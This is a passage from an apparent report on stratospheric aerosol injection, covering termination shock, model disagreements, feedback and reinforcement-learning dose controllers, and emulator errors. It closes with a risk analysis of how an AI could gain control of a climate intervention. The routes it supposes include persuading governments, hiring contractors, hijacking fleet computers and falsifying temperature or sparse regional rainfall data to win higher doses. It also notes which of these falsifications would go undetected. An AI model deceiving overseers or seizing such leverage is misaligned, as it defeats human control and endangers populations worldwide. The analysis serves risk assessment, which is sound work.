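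Sometimes the disagreement comes partly from an error. Studies of the older experiment had concluded that injection would increase winter ozone over the northern middle latitudes, but only one model clearly shows this in the new experiment. Bednarz and colleagues attribute the change mostly to the new injection sites and to differences between models, but they also point out that a bug in one of the earlier models left out the ozone-destroying reactions on the injected droplets. This mistake affected an important process and went into published projections. Researchers have since corrected it, and the global ozone loss they now find is modest.

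### What happens if the injections stop

Injected droplets fall out of the stratosphere much faster than carbon dioxide leaves the air. A little over a third of the droplets remain a year after the last flight, and less than 5% remain after three years. But about a fifth of the carbon dioxide from a release is still in the atmosphere 1,000 years later. So if a programme suddenly stops, the planet warms rapidly as the greenhouse gases it was masking take full effect. This is called *termination shock*.

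The Royal Society estimates that at least half of the masked warming would return within ten years and nearly all of it within one or two decades. If a programme masking 1.4 °C stopped, the world would warm by at least 0.7 °C in the first decade, about three times the recent rate, in addition to any warming caused by new emissions. The speed could be more harmful than the final temperature, because forests, corals and farming systems would have less time to move or adapt.

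The danger depends mainly on how much warming the programme masks. Tang and Kemp cite two proposed thresholds for a termination shock, about 0.3 °C and about 0.4 °C of masked warming. Below these levels, the masked warming would return no faster than the warming people have already experienced. A small version of this happened by accident in 2020, when new international rules cut the sulfur in ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%, which made the air cleaner and the clouds over shipping lanes slightly darker. In most model studies, the resulting warming is between 0.03 and 0.08 °C over about a decade.

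A short interruption is not dangerous, because many of the droplets stay up for months and the oceans warm slowly. Operators who resumed injections within several months could avoid a shock. If several countries kept spare aircraft, stores of sulfur and trained crews, one of them could take over in that time after an accident, an attack or a political decision to withdraw. The spare equipment would have to be far enough from the main equipment, and different enough from it, that the same event could not disable both.

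A gradual phase-out would also prevent a shock, but it takes a long time. Removing 1.4 °C of cooling evenly over 70 years would still add 0.2 °C of warming per decade, about the same as the recent rate. People could avoid most of that warming by removing carbon dioxide from the air at the same time. Some researchers therefore favour *peak shaving*, which uses injections only while temperatures exceed a target and emissions are already falling quickly, and reduces the cooling as less of it is needed.

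Termination shock complicates the advice to switch off a system that is doing harm. If the governments in the earlier example voted to end a programme that was masking a large amount of warming, they would need the controller, or a replacement, to keep the flights going for decades while reducing the dose.

### Could injection be worse than warming?

Tang and Kemp ask whether injection could contribute to a global catastrophe, which they define as the loss of 10% to 25% of the world's population together with serious disruption to a critical global system. They don't think its direct effects on nature would be enough to cause one, although they can't rule out an unforeseen tipping point. They worry mainly that another disaster could stop the injections. A nuclear war, a severe pandemic or a solar storm that destroyed electrical equipment could ground the aircraft, and the survivors would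 then face rapid warming as well. After a nuclear war, smoke and the remaining droplets might first make the world much too cold.

Tang and Kemp think that injection would make the likely outcomes of climate change milder and the unlikely ones much worse. They cite one model that puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year. If that rate held over a 70-year phase-out, the total chance would be 47%. Published estimates for a severe solar storm range from 0.46% to 20.3% over about a decade, or roughly 3% to 80% over 70 years. These figures are too uncertain for a precise forecast, but the length of the commitment matters because a risk that seems small in any one year may become substantial over several decades.

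Other researchers reply that termination shock would be easy to avoid. Countries would have strong reasons not to stop, they would have months to restart, and restarting would cost little compared with the damage. Tang and Kemp doubt that governments in a crisis would act so sensibly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, another three billion vaccine doses would, by one estimate, have cost at most $120 billion and brought $17.4 trillion in benefits, yet governments didn't produce enough. This is a fair warning about relying on cooperation, but it is weaker evidence about restarting flights, which a single country with spare aircraft might be able to do alone.

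David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago, is much more optimistic. At a panel in New York on 21 September 2026, he said that 25 years of research had found few significant new risks and "no showstoppers". *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026), a news release from the research publisher Frontiers, reports his remarks. Keith argued that scientists have had plenty of incentive to look for fundamental problems. He judged the harms small compared with the benefits when the cooling is relatively small and balanced between the hemispheres. He also accepted that there are legitimate concerns about governance and that no such intervention is free of harm.

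The GeoMIP results mostly support Keith on the programme he describes. A global rainfall loss of under 1% and an ozone loss of 1% to 2% are harmful but not catastrophic. His point about incentives is less persuasive, because researchers can only find the risks their models can represent, and the models share many assumptions.

Keith disagrees with Tang and Kemp less about physics than about whether a programme that began small would stay small while emissions continued, which climate science cannot settle. Keith was judging a small, balanced programme, for which a sudden stop would be fairly mild. Tang and Kemp worry most about a large one, and they suspect that governments would turn to injection as an emergency response to severe warming. They also say that none of the direct impacts they reviewed seems capable of causing a global catastrophe, particularly if the programme is limited.

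Both positions have to be compared with what happens if nobody injects anything. The United Nations Environment Programme expects warming to peak at about 3.1 °C this century if current policies continue. Scientists rate the main global risks as high or very high above 2.5 °C, including extreme weather, species loss and irreversible changes such as melting ice sheets. The Royal Society concludes that a coordinated programme could reduce many of these harms, including wildfires, extreme rainfall and rising seas. It adds that the two sets of risks are very difficult to compare in numbers, and Tang and Kemp do not attempt to do so.

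A programme that masked 1.4 °C would lower that peak to about 1.7 °C while it lasted. If it suddenly ended, the world would warm to roughly the temperature it would have reached anyway, so the extra harm would come from the speed of the change. In their most alarming comparison, with the worst mass extinction on record, Tang and Kemp assume that 6 °C of warming returns, almost twice the total warming that current policies are expected to cause.

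The comparison becomes less favourable to geoengineering if the cooling leads governments to delay cutting emissions. *Geoengineering*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Lazard, Bissett and Dyke, 2025), counts such delay among the catastrophic risks. The masked warming would keep growing, and if the programme were then interrupted, the world would become hotter than if nobody had started. On present evidence, a small, temporary programme alongside rapid emissions cuts looks less dangerous than the warming it would prevent, but a large programme that replaced those cuts could be more dangerous.

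### A hard decision for people or machines

Stratospheric aerosol injection would begin to cool the surface within a couple of years, whereas cutting emissions takes decades to have much effect on temperature. That speed would appeal to a decision-maker under pressure, but it also means that one government, or one automated controller, could change the climate for everyone before other countries had agreed on a response. Countries that objected could not opt out, because the droplets would spread over their territory too.

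No single setting suits every place. In one GeoMIP model, injecting equal amounts at 30° north and south leaves the northern hemisphere too cool and the southern too warm, which suggests moving some of the injections south. In two others, the Arctic stays several degrees too warm, which suggests moving them towards the poles. A controller trained on one of these models could, with high confidence, make adjustments that would be wrong in the others.

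The people who started a programme could not know when it would end. It might last for decades or centuries, depending on future emissions, progress in carbon removal and how sensitive the climate turns out to be. Later generations would have to maintain it or carefully phase it out, even if they would not have chosen to start it.

No one could rely on early results to correct a bad decision, either. The Royal Society describes four simulations of the same injection programme that differ only in natural variability. In the first ten years after injections began, the temperature in Beijing rose in two simulations, levelled off in another and fell in the fourth. Residents could easily mistake natural variability for the programme's success or failure. Rainfall varies even more, so changes in it would take longer to detect.

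A small trial could test the aircraft and show how the droplets form, but not what a full programme would do to the monsoon. A three-month experiment in the tropics would need three times the effect of the Pinatubo eruption to produce a clearly measurable change in the Earth's energy balance. Operators could limit the damage from an early mistake by starting with a low dose and raising it slowly. But the regional effects of the low dose might take decades to become clear, and operators would have to decide long before then whether to increase it.

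## What happens when a machine is given a climate target to meet

The operators of a cooling programme would have to choose each year's dose before they knew all the effects of the last one. Engineers handle the same problem in aircraft and chemical plants by repeatedly measuring the system, comparing the measurement with a target and adjusting the controls. The engineer Douglas MacMartin and the climate scientist Ben Kravitz have spent more than a decade applying this method to stratospheric aerosol injection. Their algorithm runs only inside climate models, but it is the closest real counterpart to the climate controller in the running example.

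### Correcting errors nobody predicted

A government could use a climate model to calculate every future dose in advance and then follow that schedule, which engineers call *open-loop* control. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (Cavraro, 2024) explains that such plans are very sensitive to model errors because nothing corrects them. In *closed-loop* or *feedback* control, the government keeps adjusting the dose based on measurements of the real system. *Geoengineering the Earth's Climate* (MacMartin and Kravitz, 2019) presents feedback as the way to engineer a system that people don't understand.

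The most common kind of feedback in injection research is a *proportional–integral* controller:

injection = first guess + P × (latest error) + I × (sum of all errors so far)

The error is how far the measured temperature is above the target. Engineers choose P and I, which determine how strongly the controller reacts. The sum of past errors keeps growing while the world is too warm, so the injection keeps rising until the error is gone.

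Suppose each million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year cools the world by 0.11 °C, as in the GeoMIP experiment. The engineers guess 10 million tonnes will be enough, but meeting the target takes 12.5 million, so in the first year the world is 0.28 °C too warm. For simplicity, P is zero and the temperature is assumed to respond fully within a year. The table gives the temperature error for three values of I (in million tonnes per degree).

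| Year | I = 4 | I = 9 | I = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.28 °C | +0.28 °C | +0.28 °C |
| 2 | +0.15 °C | 0.00 °C | −0.33 °C |
| 3 | +0.09 °C | 0.00 °C | +0.40 °C |
| 4 | +0.05 °C | 0.00 °C | −0.48 °C |

The controller compensates for a bad estimate within a few years at the lowest setting, even without information about what was wrong. At the highest setting, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

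The middle setting looks perfect only because the example leaves out weather, which makes real temperatures vary by chance. If that variation were independent from year to year, a controller with I = 9 would respond in full to every year that was warm by chance, and the random swings would become 41% larger than with no controller. With I = 4 they would become 13% larger. MacMartin, Kravitz and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics of the Coupled Human-Climate System*, found that some amplification of this kind is unavoidable. Delay makes it worse, and rapid correction can make the climate oscillate. The delay might come from averaging several years of data or from governments taking time to decide, so governments that wanted to approve each change would have to accept gentler corrections.

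### Three temperature patterns

Holding the average temperature steady is not enough. Carbon dioxide warms the north more than the south and the poles more than the equator, and a simple dimming of the Sun doesn't reverse those differences accurately. Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, therefore gave their controller three numbers to hold at their 2020 levels. Each is an average of surface temperature over the whole Earth, with weights that depend on latitude φ:

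- T₀, the ordinary average, gives every place a weight of 1.
- T₁ uses sin φ, which is positive in the north and negative in the south, so it rises if the north warms more.
- T₂ uses (3 sin² φ − 1) ÷ 2, which runs from −0.5 at the equator to 1 at the poles, so it rises if the poles warm more.

Once a year, the algorithm compared these numbers with their targets and adjusted the injections at 15° and 30° north and south. The simulation ran from 2020 to 2099 with very high greenhouse gas emissions. All three numbers stayed on target, even though the team knew only roughly how the model would respond. In the last year, the algorithm set injections at 51 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, roughly what three to five Pinatubo eruptions would release.

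The side effects appeared in parts of the climate that the three numbers did not measure. All three are annual averages, and the controller met them even though summers were too cold and winters too warm. The water cycle was also weaker than in 2020. Kravitz and colleagues suggest that some of these remaining changes could become objectives too. They also call choosing the objectives "a task that we are not qualified to undertake".

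Feedback thus makes a controller more competent at reaching its target, and competence is the second of the four conditions for harm. Feedback does not correct an incomplete goal, which is the first condition. The algorithm compensates if a tonne of sulfur dioxide cools the world less than expected, but it changes nothing if the rain fails while the three temperatures are right.

Adding more targets is a limited remedy, because four injection rates can hold at most four independent quantities steady. In *The Engineering of Climate Engineering*, MacMartin and Kravitz (2019) point out that people care about more things than there are independent controls. They know from simulations that at least three things can be controlled and are fairly sure that the limit is below 100, but nobody knows where it lies between those numbers.

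### A proposal with 73 controls

In *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, University of Oxford researchers Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019) suggested that machine learning might handle far more controls. Earlier work had treated aerosol injection as a problem with only a few dimensions. Simulations had suggested that careless injection could do serious harm in some regions, including India and West Africa, and this harm might lead to conflict between states.

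One proposal would divide the atmosphere into 73 bands of latitude and let a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, choose one of ten injection levels for each. A single decision would have 10⁷³ possible settings, too many to test one by one.

Such training needs a huge number of attempts, and a full climate model is too slow to run that many. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold planned to train on an *emulator* instead, a neural network that quickly approximates a climate model's results. They tuned theirs on 2,000 outputs from HadCM3, a widely used British model. Each training episode would last ten simulated years, and the worst-affected cell on the model's map would determine the reward, so that a policy could not offset a disaster in one place with small improvements everywhere else.

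They presented this in the "Ideas Track" of a workshop on climate change and AI, and reported no trained policy.

### Scoring three plans

Their choice of reward matters more than their choice of algorithm, as an invented example with two equal regions shows. Each plan in the table leaves some error in temperature and rainfall compared with the climate people want. The worst-region rule gives each region 1 penalty point per degree of temperature error and 0.1 points per percentage point of lost rain, then counts only the higher total.

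| Plan | Region 1 | Region 2 | Error in mean temperature | Worst-region penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 °C, rain unchanged | −0.5 °C, 20% less rain | 0 °C | 2.5 |
| B | +0.3 °C, 5% less rain | +0.3 °C, 5% less rain | 0.3 °C | 0.8 |
| C | +0.1 °C, 3% less rain | +0.1 °C, 3% less rain | 0.1 °C | 0.4 |

A controller that scores plans by mean temperature will pick plan A, which leaves one region too warm and the other too cold by the same amount. The average is exactly on target, but the second region loses a fifth of its rain.

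Between plans A and B, the worst-region rule favors B, whose worst region scores 0.8, compared with 2.5 for A's. The choice doesn't depend on the exact weights, because plan A's second region is worse off in both temperature and rainfall than any region under plan B.

A third option, plan C, also destroys part of the ozone layer. It wins under the worst-region rule, with a penalty of only 0.4, because the score doesn't include ozone. The better rule fixed the failure its designers had in mind but not the next one, as happened in Russell's carbon dioxide story. The designers could add ozone to the score at 0.1 points per percentage point lost. If plan C destroyed 10% of the ozone, its penalty would rise to 1.4 and plan B would win. But someone would first have to think of ozone and then decide how much ozone loss is as bad as a degree of warming.

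Whether the three temperature patterns would reveal the problem with plan A depends on where the two regions are. If region 1 were the northern hemisphere and region 2 the southern, T₁ would rise and the controller would respond. If the regions were at the same latitude, as much of West Africa and India are, none of the three patterns would show the problem, because they weight all places at a given latitude equally.

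### The same choice in a climate model

Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, ran a real version of this comparison. They warmed the oceans in a simplified climate model by 4 °C. An optimiser then chose how much to cool the sea surface in five latitude bands to return land temperatures to normal.

The model is *differentiable*, so a computer can work backward through its calculations to find how a small change in each band would alter the result. Because weather is chaotic, these backward calculations are useful for only about two weeks. The optimiser therefore planned eight days at a time for two years.

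In some runs its objective was the average land temperature. In others it was mostly that average, plus a penalty for errors in how the warmth was distributed, and neither objective included rain.

| Result | Average temperature as objective | Temperature pattern as objective |
|---|---|---|
| Land warming removed | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Cut in the mean squared temperature error on land | 12-fold | 27-fold |
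| Share of the cooling in the equatorial band | 34% | 21% |
| Rain near the equator | Too little, by about as much as warming had made it too heavy | Close to normal |

The plan that dried out the equator looks slightly better on the first row alone. The optimiser found it because cooling the equatorial ocean lowered the average temperature efficiently, but that cooling also suppressed the tropical storms that bring the rain. The alternative plan took only about 10% more effort.

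The result is encouraging because a more detailed temperature target also protected rainfall, which was not a target. This is like choosing plan B over plan A by looking at the two regions' temperatures separately. But the result may not carry over to aerosols. Dubey and colleagues note that in earlier simulations of injection, controllers with a few temperature targets did not restore rainfall unless it was also a target. Their set-up cools the sea directly and includes no aerosols.

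They also varied the number of controls. With three bands instead of five, the optimiser still removed about three quarters of the land warming but did not improve rainfall. Seven bands improved temperature a good deal but rainfall hardly at all. When they split the five bands into 30 patches, the results got worse, perhaps because the best solution was harder to find. These results partly support the complaint in the 2019 proposal that earlier work used too few controls, but they give no reason to expect 73 to be much better than seven.

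### A controller that learned by trial

*Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Koll and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the first study to train a reinforcement-learning controller inside a full three-dimensional climate model. The researchers used an older model with a simplified ocean and abruptly doubled its carbon dioxide. Every month for 30 simulated years, a neural network received the state of the climate and set the amount of aerosol in seven bands of latitude. Its penalty combined errors in temperature with errors in rainfall minus evaporation. The researchers then reset the climate model and repeated the run to continue training the network.

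The untrained network scored −400, where zero would be perfect. After 34 attempts it reached −99, a penalty one-fifth smaller than the −124 scored by the best constant, uniform layer of aerosol. This is a modest gain over a simple baseline, and Quan and colleagues have not yet compared their method with the feedback controllers that other researchers use.

When injection started at the same time as the warming, the network kept the aerosol roughly constant. When injection started after the world had warmed by another 1.5 °C, the network released about 50% more at first and came down to the steady level over ten years. It had not been given the information that oceans respond slowly, but it had in effect learned that a large early release lowers the temperature sooner.

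Quan and colleagues regard this as a warning. People would want to start with small doses and test their effects, but a programme meant to reverse existing warming would have an incentive to do the opposite. The reward included no term for caution.

The researchers anticipated that a network could raise its score by damping the climate's natural variation, because each departure from the target lowers the score. They therefore scored five-year averages instead of single months. This prevented large changes in that variation, although in one of the three tasks the network still made the climate slightly steadier than it would naturally be.

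These results come from an idealised model in which winds couldn't move the aerosol and particles couldn't grow. They show that reinforcement learning can find workable strategies, including ones its designers hadn't specified. A proportional–integral controller can't produce unexpected strategies, because engineers have fixed its formula and can work out in advance how it will react to any reading.

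### After the last scored year

A policy trained on ten-year episodes is not scored on what happens in year eleven. Suppose the world is 1.5 °C too warm and the score counts only temperature. A policy that masks 1.4 °C has an error of 0.1 °C a year, while one that masks 0.3 °C has an error of 1.2 °C, so training will strongly favour the first. But if the flights stop in year eleven, only the first policy leaves people facing termination shock. Masking more of the warming may still be the better choice, but that depends on how likely the flights are to stop, which a ten-year score doesn't take into account. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold mention the danger of stopping in their introduction, but their reward would not have counted it.

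*On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (Soldatenko and Yusupov, 2017) unintentionally shows that a plan can meet a temperature target on its deadline while allowing much higher temperatures beforehand. The paper uses a very simple model of the Earth's energy balance to find the least aerosol that would return the temperature in 2100 to its 2020 level. Because early cooling fades before the deadline, the solution was to use little aerosol at first and more and more later. With high emissions, the modeled temperature was 2.8 °C above the target in 2085 and exactly on target in 2100.

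They then required the temperature to stay within 1 °C of the 2020 level throughout. That ended the overheating, but the largest releases still came in the final year. Without injection, their model would have been 3.8 °C warmer by then. A sudden stop would therefore do the most damage just when the solution counts as a success.

A longer horizon helps if the simulation sometimes stops the programme early. A thirty-year horizon would then include the consequences of a stop in year eleven. Training only on uninterrupted programmes gives a controller no incentive to keep the masked warming small.

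### When the emulator is wrong

Quan and colleagues estimate that training their controller in one of today's best climate models would take about two months on 2,000 processors. An emulator would be far faster, but an optimiser that uses one to find the best plan can, without anyone intending it, choose a plan that scores well only because of the emulator's errors.

Suppose an optimiser searches many plans that are all exactly as good as plan B, with a true penalty of 0.8, and the emulator's estimates have small random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Among ten such plans, the best-looking one will appear on average to have a penalty of 0.65. The best-looking of 1,000 will appear to have 0.48, and of a million, 0.31, which would beat plan C. Searching more plans lowers the estimated penalty of the best-looking one because the optimiser is more likely to find a plan that the emulator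 overrates, but the true penalty is still 0.8.

The errors will often be worse than random, because geoengineering creates conditions outside an emulator's training data. There is no past example of high carbon dioxide together with a thick, permanent layer of aerosol. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026) tests emulators on scenarios of this type. In most of them, each influence on the climate stays within the range of the training data and only the combination is new, but the stratospheric injection scenario is an extreme stress test.

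Dubey and colleagues repeated their experiment with LUCIE, an emulator trained on a record of past weather. When the oceans warmed by 4 °C, land warmed by 3.8 °C in their physics-based model but by 1.8 °C in LUCIE.

The error changed which cooling plans looked effective. Cooling all five bands by 4 °C cut the squared temperature error on land about 17-fold in the physics-based model. In LUCIE, the same cooling left land temperatures slightly further from normal than doing nothing. When the optimiser was run directly on LUCIE with the pattern objective, it put the least cooling in the band at 45° north, where it had put the most in the physics-based model. This plan looked successful when tested in LUCIE, where it removed 82% of the land warming. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with machine learning, warmed by a realistic 3.9 °C and led to much the same plan as the physics-based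 model.

### Correct readings and a wrong climate

A controller responds to measurements, which may be on target even when the climate is not. Suppose thermometers cover 80% of the Earth's surface. If the temperature there is exactly right and the other 20% is 2 °C too warm, the true average is 0.4 °C too high, but the controller registers no error. An optimiser with fine enough control could produce this result without tampering with anything, because its score improves only when it cools the measured places.

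Marine cloud brightening would make this easier than stratospheric injection would, because its effects are local. The harder problem for injection is that parts of the climate are poorly measured. MacMartin and Kravitz give the example of the deep ocean, which strongly influences how the climate behaves over decades.

The three models that Dubey and colleagues used each define "near-surface temperature" differently. One uses a blend of ground and air temperature, another uses the air temperature two metres up, and the third uses the air temperature at a fixed pressure. A controller that moved from one model to another would therefore be keeping a slightly different quantity on target.

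### How engineers guard against these failures

The oldest safeguard is to design a controller in one climate model and test it in another. Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues did this in *Explicit feedback and the management of uncertainty in meeting climate objectives* (2014), using a second full model as a stand-in for the real world, and the controller met its target there too. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold likewise planned to check their emulator's results in full climate models. This is a good defence against overrated plans. If the second model's errors are independent of the emulator's, the plan that appeared to have a penalty of 0.31 will, on average, have a penalty of 0.8 when tested in the second model.

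The results have become less reassuring as the targets have become more ambitious. Henry, Haywood and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of UKESM1 and CESM2 simulations*, tested the same strategy with the three temperature targets in an American and a British model. The strategy met the targets in the American model but left considerable Arctic warming in the British one. Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM*, then looked for the best strategy in a model from each family. The best strategy was to inject mainly at low latitudes in the American model and at high latitudes in the British one, chiefly because the models differ in where greenhouse gases warm the planet most. At most one of these strategies can be right for the real Earth. Brody's team expects a real deployment to reduce the uncertainty.

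Slow adjustment is the second safeguard. The algorithm that Kravitz's team developed changes its doses once a year. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) used it to simulate programmes that had to bring the temperature down, and moved the targets gradually over the first ten years. A slow controller is less likely to react to random weather, and it gives people time to notice effects that the score leaves out. But it also corrects real errors slowly, and a reward like the one Quan's team used will favour faster changes unless its designers limit how fast the dose may rise.

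The third is to make uncertainty part of the decision. Suppose plan C's penalty is 0.4 in one model and 1.2 in another, while plan B's is 0.8 and 0.9. Plan C has the lower average penalty, 0.80 against 0.85, but a cautious designer would choose plan B because its worst penalty is 0.9 rather than 1.2. Brody and colleagues similarly searched for injection sites that would work in both of their models. Sites at 15° and 60° north and south performed reasonably well in both, though not quite as well as the best strategy for each model.

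The benefit of refining an injection strategy depends on the amount of cooling. Brody, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using optimization tools to explore stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, predict that at 1 °C of cooling, some strategies would balance regional temperature and rainfall better than any yet simulated. At lower levels of cooling, the differences might be too small to detect. A small programme therefore has less to gain from a sophisticated optimiser and could use a simple controller that people understand.

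None of the three safeguards would have prevented the choice of plan C in the original example. If ten models gave matching predictions for temperature and rainfall, plan C would rank first in all of them, and a slow, cautious controller would still reach it, only more gradually. Dubey and colleagues recommend a different check, which is to judge every plan on quantities that were not in its objective. They discovered the drying at the equator this way. The check works only for things the model simulates, so a model without aerosols could not have revealed their effect on ozone.

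## How an AI could come to control a climate intervention

The controllers that engineers have built so far act only on simulated atmospheres. To change the real one, a system would need aircraft, sulfur, bases and crews, or influence over whoever had them. This physical leverage is the third of the four conditions for harm, and an AI could gain it in several ways.

### From a decision to a physical effect

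A government running a cooling programme might let an AI set the injection doses because the AI had done well in simulations, as the network that Quan's team trained did in an idealised climate model. No such programme exists, so no such network has a fleet to control. There is also less reason to automate this job than many others. A power grid may need corrections within seconds, too fast for any committee, but an injection programme might need one a year, which would give ministers time to read a proposed change and refuse it.

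Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not amount to losing control, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In a climate programme, the option of replacing the system would probably weaken first. After 20 years of adjustments by one controller, nobody would know how a different one would handle the same fleet, and a long pause in the intervention to find out would let the masked warming return. Decision rights could weaken too, because a minister can judge a single annual dose but could hardly judge the 876 numbers a year needed for monthly settings in 73 bands of latitude, even if the minister still had to approve them.

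A system that only gave advice could have almost as much influence if officials usually followed it. AI models already make good weather forecasts, and a government that relies on them for next week's storms may be inclined to trust their advice on injecting aerosols. But a service that issues a ten-day forecast every day can check more than 3,600 of them in ten years, while a system that recommends a thirty-year injection plan will not have one finished result in that time. Officials would therefore lack a track record that justified following the advice, although they might follow it anyway if they were in a hurry.

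An AI could also try to persuade people to start a programme they had not been planning, or to continue one they wanted to stop. Changing one person's mind in a conversation is much easier than persuading a government. A large programme needs a treasury to fund it every year and several countries to provide bases, and nobody has shown that an AI can persuade them all and keep them persuaded for the decades it would take.

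An AI could also pay contractors to carry out an intervention, since contractors will work for customers they have never met. In 2012, as the magazine Prospect recounts, the American businessman Russ George dumped 100 tons of iron sulphate into the sea off Canada from a rented fishing boat, hoping to grow algae that would absorb carbon dioxide. An AI with a bank account could in principle commission something similar. A fleet of aircraft for injecting aerosols into the stratosphere would be much harder to order. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) point out in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* that the few companies able to design the aircraft depend heavily on their home governments. They think these companies would be extremely unlikely to build such a fleet without at least tacit official support.

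Finally, an AI could operate the equipment itself. The most detailed design for an injection aircraft has an ordinary cockpit with two pilots and a payload operator, so that regulators would certify it sooner. Later versions might fly without a crew. People would still have to load molten sulfur, overhaul engines and maintain runways, and they could refuse. To replace them, an AI would need robots that could do all this work reliably for years, which nobody has yet. An AI that broke into the fleet's computers could take control only of aircraft that people had already built and were still servicing.

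### The aircraft and the bill

No existing aircraft can release enough sulfur at the height needed to spread droplets worldwide, which is about 20 km in the tropics and subtropics. Airliners cannot fly that high, fighter jets cannot stay near that height, and NASA's research aircraft can carry only about a tonne. A purpose-built aircraft would weigh about as much as a medium-sized airliner but have roughly twice the wing area and four engines instead of two. It could carry 25 tonnes of molten sulfur and burn it on board. Carrying sulfur instead of sulfur dioxide would halve the load, because each tonne of sulfur makes two tonnes of sulfur dioxide.

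At the GeoMIP experiment's rate of 0.11 °C per million tonnes, cooling the world by 1 °C takes about 9 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. The table shows that amount multiplied by estimates of the cost of lifting a tonne, in 2018 dollars.

| Delivery method | Cost per tonne | Yearly cost of 1 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built aircraft | $1,400 | $13 billion |
| Large naval-style guns | $19,000 | $170 billion |
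| Balloons | $40,000 | $360 billion |
| NASA's existing ER-2 aircraft | $50,000 | $450 billion |
| Falcon Heavy rocket | $71,000 | $650 billion |

The rocket figure is generous, because it assumes that reaching 20 km would cost only a twentieth as much as reaching orbit. The first row covers development, building and flying but not monitoring the climate. Horton and colleagues give a higher figure for a large programme, tens of billions of dollars a year. Major economies could easily afford that, and the richest companies or individuals possibly could. The spending would have to continue for as long as the cooling did. In *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100*, Smith (2020) assumes that a programme lasting until the end of the century would need three successive generations of aircraft.

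Time is a bigger obstacle than money. In one costed plan, engineers spend seven years and about $3.6 billion before the first working flight. In the first year of operation, eight aircraft make 4,000 flights and cool the world by 0.02 °C. By the fifteenth year, which is 22 years after the decision to begin, 95 aircraft are making 60,000 flights a year and the cooling has reached 0.3 °C. A military-style crash programme could save several years at a much higher cost.

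Horton and colleagues consider which states could carry out a faster programme that cools the world by 1 °C by 2050. They do not think such a programme would be sensible, because temperatures would fall at about 0.5 °C per decade, more than twice as fast as they are now rising. By their count, ten states could build the aircraft: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Six of these already have access to suitable bases on both sides of the equator.

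Only the United States and China could continue a geoengineering programme if other countries strongly objected. Horton and colleagues imagine India starting a programme that both opposed. China could cut off the ingredients that India's drug industry imports, and either country could attack India's digital infrastructure. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate. According to SRM360's guide *Unilateral deployment*, even powerful countries would face constraints that made acting alone less attractive.

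If this is right, an AI that wanted fast, large-scale cooling would need one of two governments to consent, or at least not to notice. The argument is weaker for smaller programmes. The stratosphere begins much lower near the poles, and according to SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, modified versions of existing aircraft could reach it there. More countries could attempt a polar programme, and start sooner.

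### Could it be done in secret?

The costed plan would be easy to notice in its first year, when airliner-sized aircraft with unusually long wings would take off 11 times a day from two bases. The cooling that year would be far too small to distinguish from natural variation, so other countries would discover the programme many years before it had much effect. An operator might try to hide by flying from a single remote island near the equator, but its aircraft would then have to fly up to 2,000 miles north and south, which would roughly double the fleet and the cost. Releasing all the sulfur at the equator would avoid these long flights but require more sulfur for the same cooling.

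Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, explore a different arrangement, in which private groups release the material from large numbers of small balloons. If each balloon carried a kilogram of sulfur dioxide, 1 °C of cooling would take about 9 billion launches a year, or 25 million a day. That is probably too many for an AI to organise, even if it could hire thousands of people online.

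An AI could falsify the data behind a decision much more easily than it could hide a fleet of aircraft. Suppose governments already run an open programme that uses 12.5 million tonnes a year, and rely on an AI to report global temperature. If it reports temperatures 0.1 °C too high, they will approve roughly another 0.9 million tonnes, an increase of 7%. Every flight would be public and legal, and the increase would not look suspicious because climate models' estimates of how much a programme of this size needs differ by more than a fifth.

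Several scientific groups publish their own estimates of global temperature, so false global temperature figures would probably be discovered soon. False rainfall figures for a region with few weather stations might go unnoticed for a long time. Satellites can spot an unauthorised fleet, but detecting that an authorised fleet is acting on bad information requires someone outside the programme to measure its effects.

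### Who is trying to build the hardware

Two start-ups have moved into a field that used to consist mostly of university researchers and nonprofits. The better funded is Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company developing a reflective particle to replace sulfur. Mathiesen and Hiar report in *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun* that it raised $60 million in October 2025, for a total of $75 million, which was far more than any earlier investment in solar geoengineering. That total is about 2% of the costed plan's spending before its first flight, and less than the price of one of the plan's aircraft, roughly $100 million.

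In November 2025, Prospect reported that Stardust might begin outdoor experiments in April 2026. By February, the company's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, was ruling out outdoor tests for the time being, according to DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026). He promised to start publishing research that year and said governments would make any decision about deployment. Stardust had not yet disclosed what its particle is made of, but described the ingredients as safe and chemically inert in the stratosphere. David Keith, one of Horton's co-authors, replied that a particle that is safe there may have changed into something dangerous by the time it comes down. He also doubts that private competition suits a technology that depends on public trust and is so hard to test.

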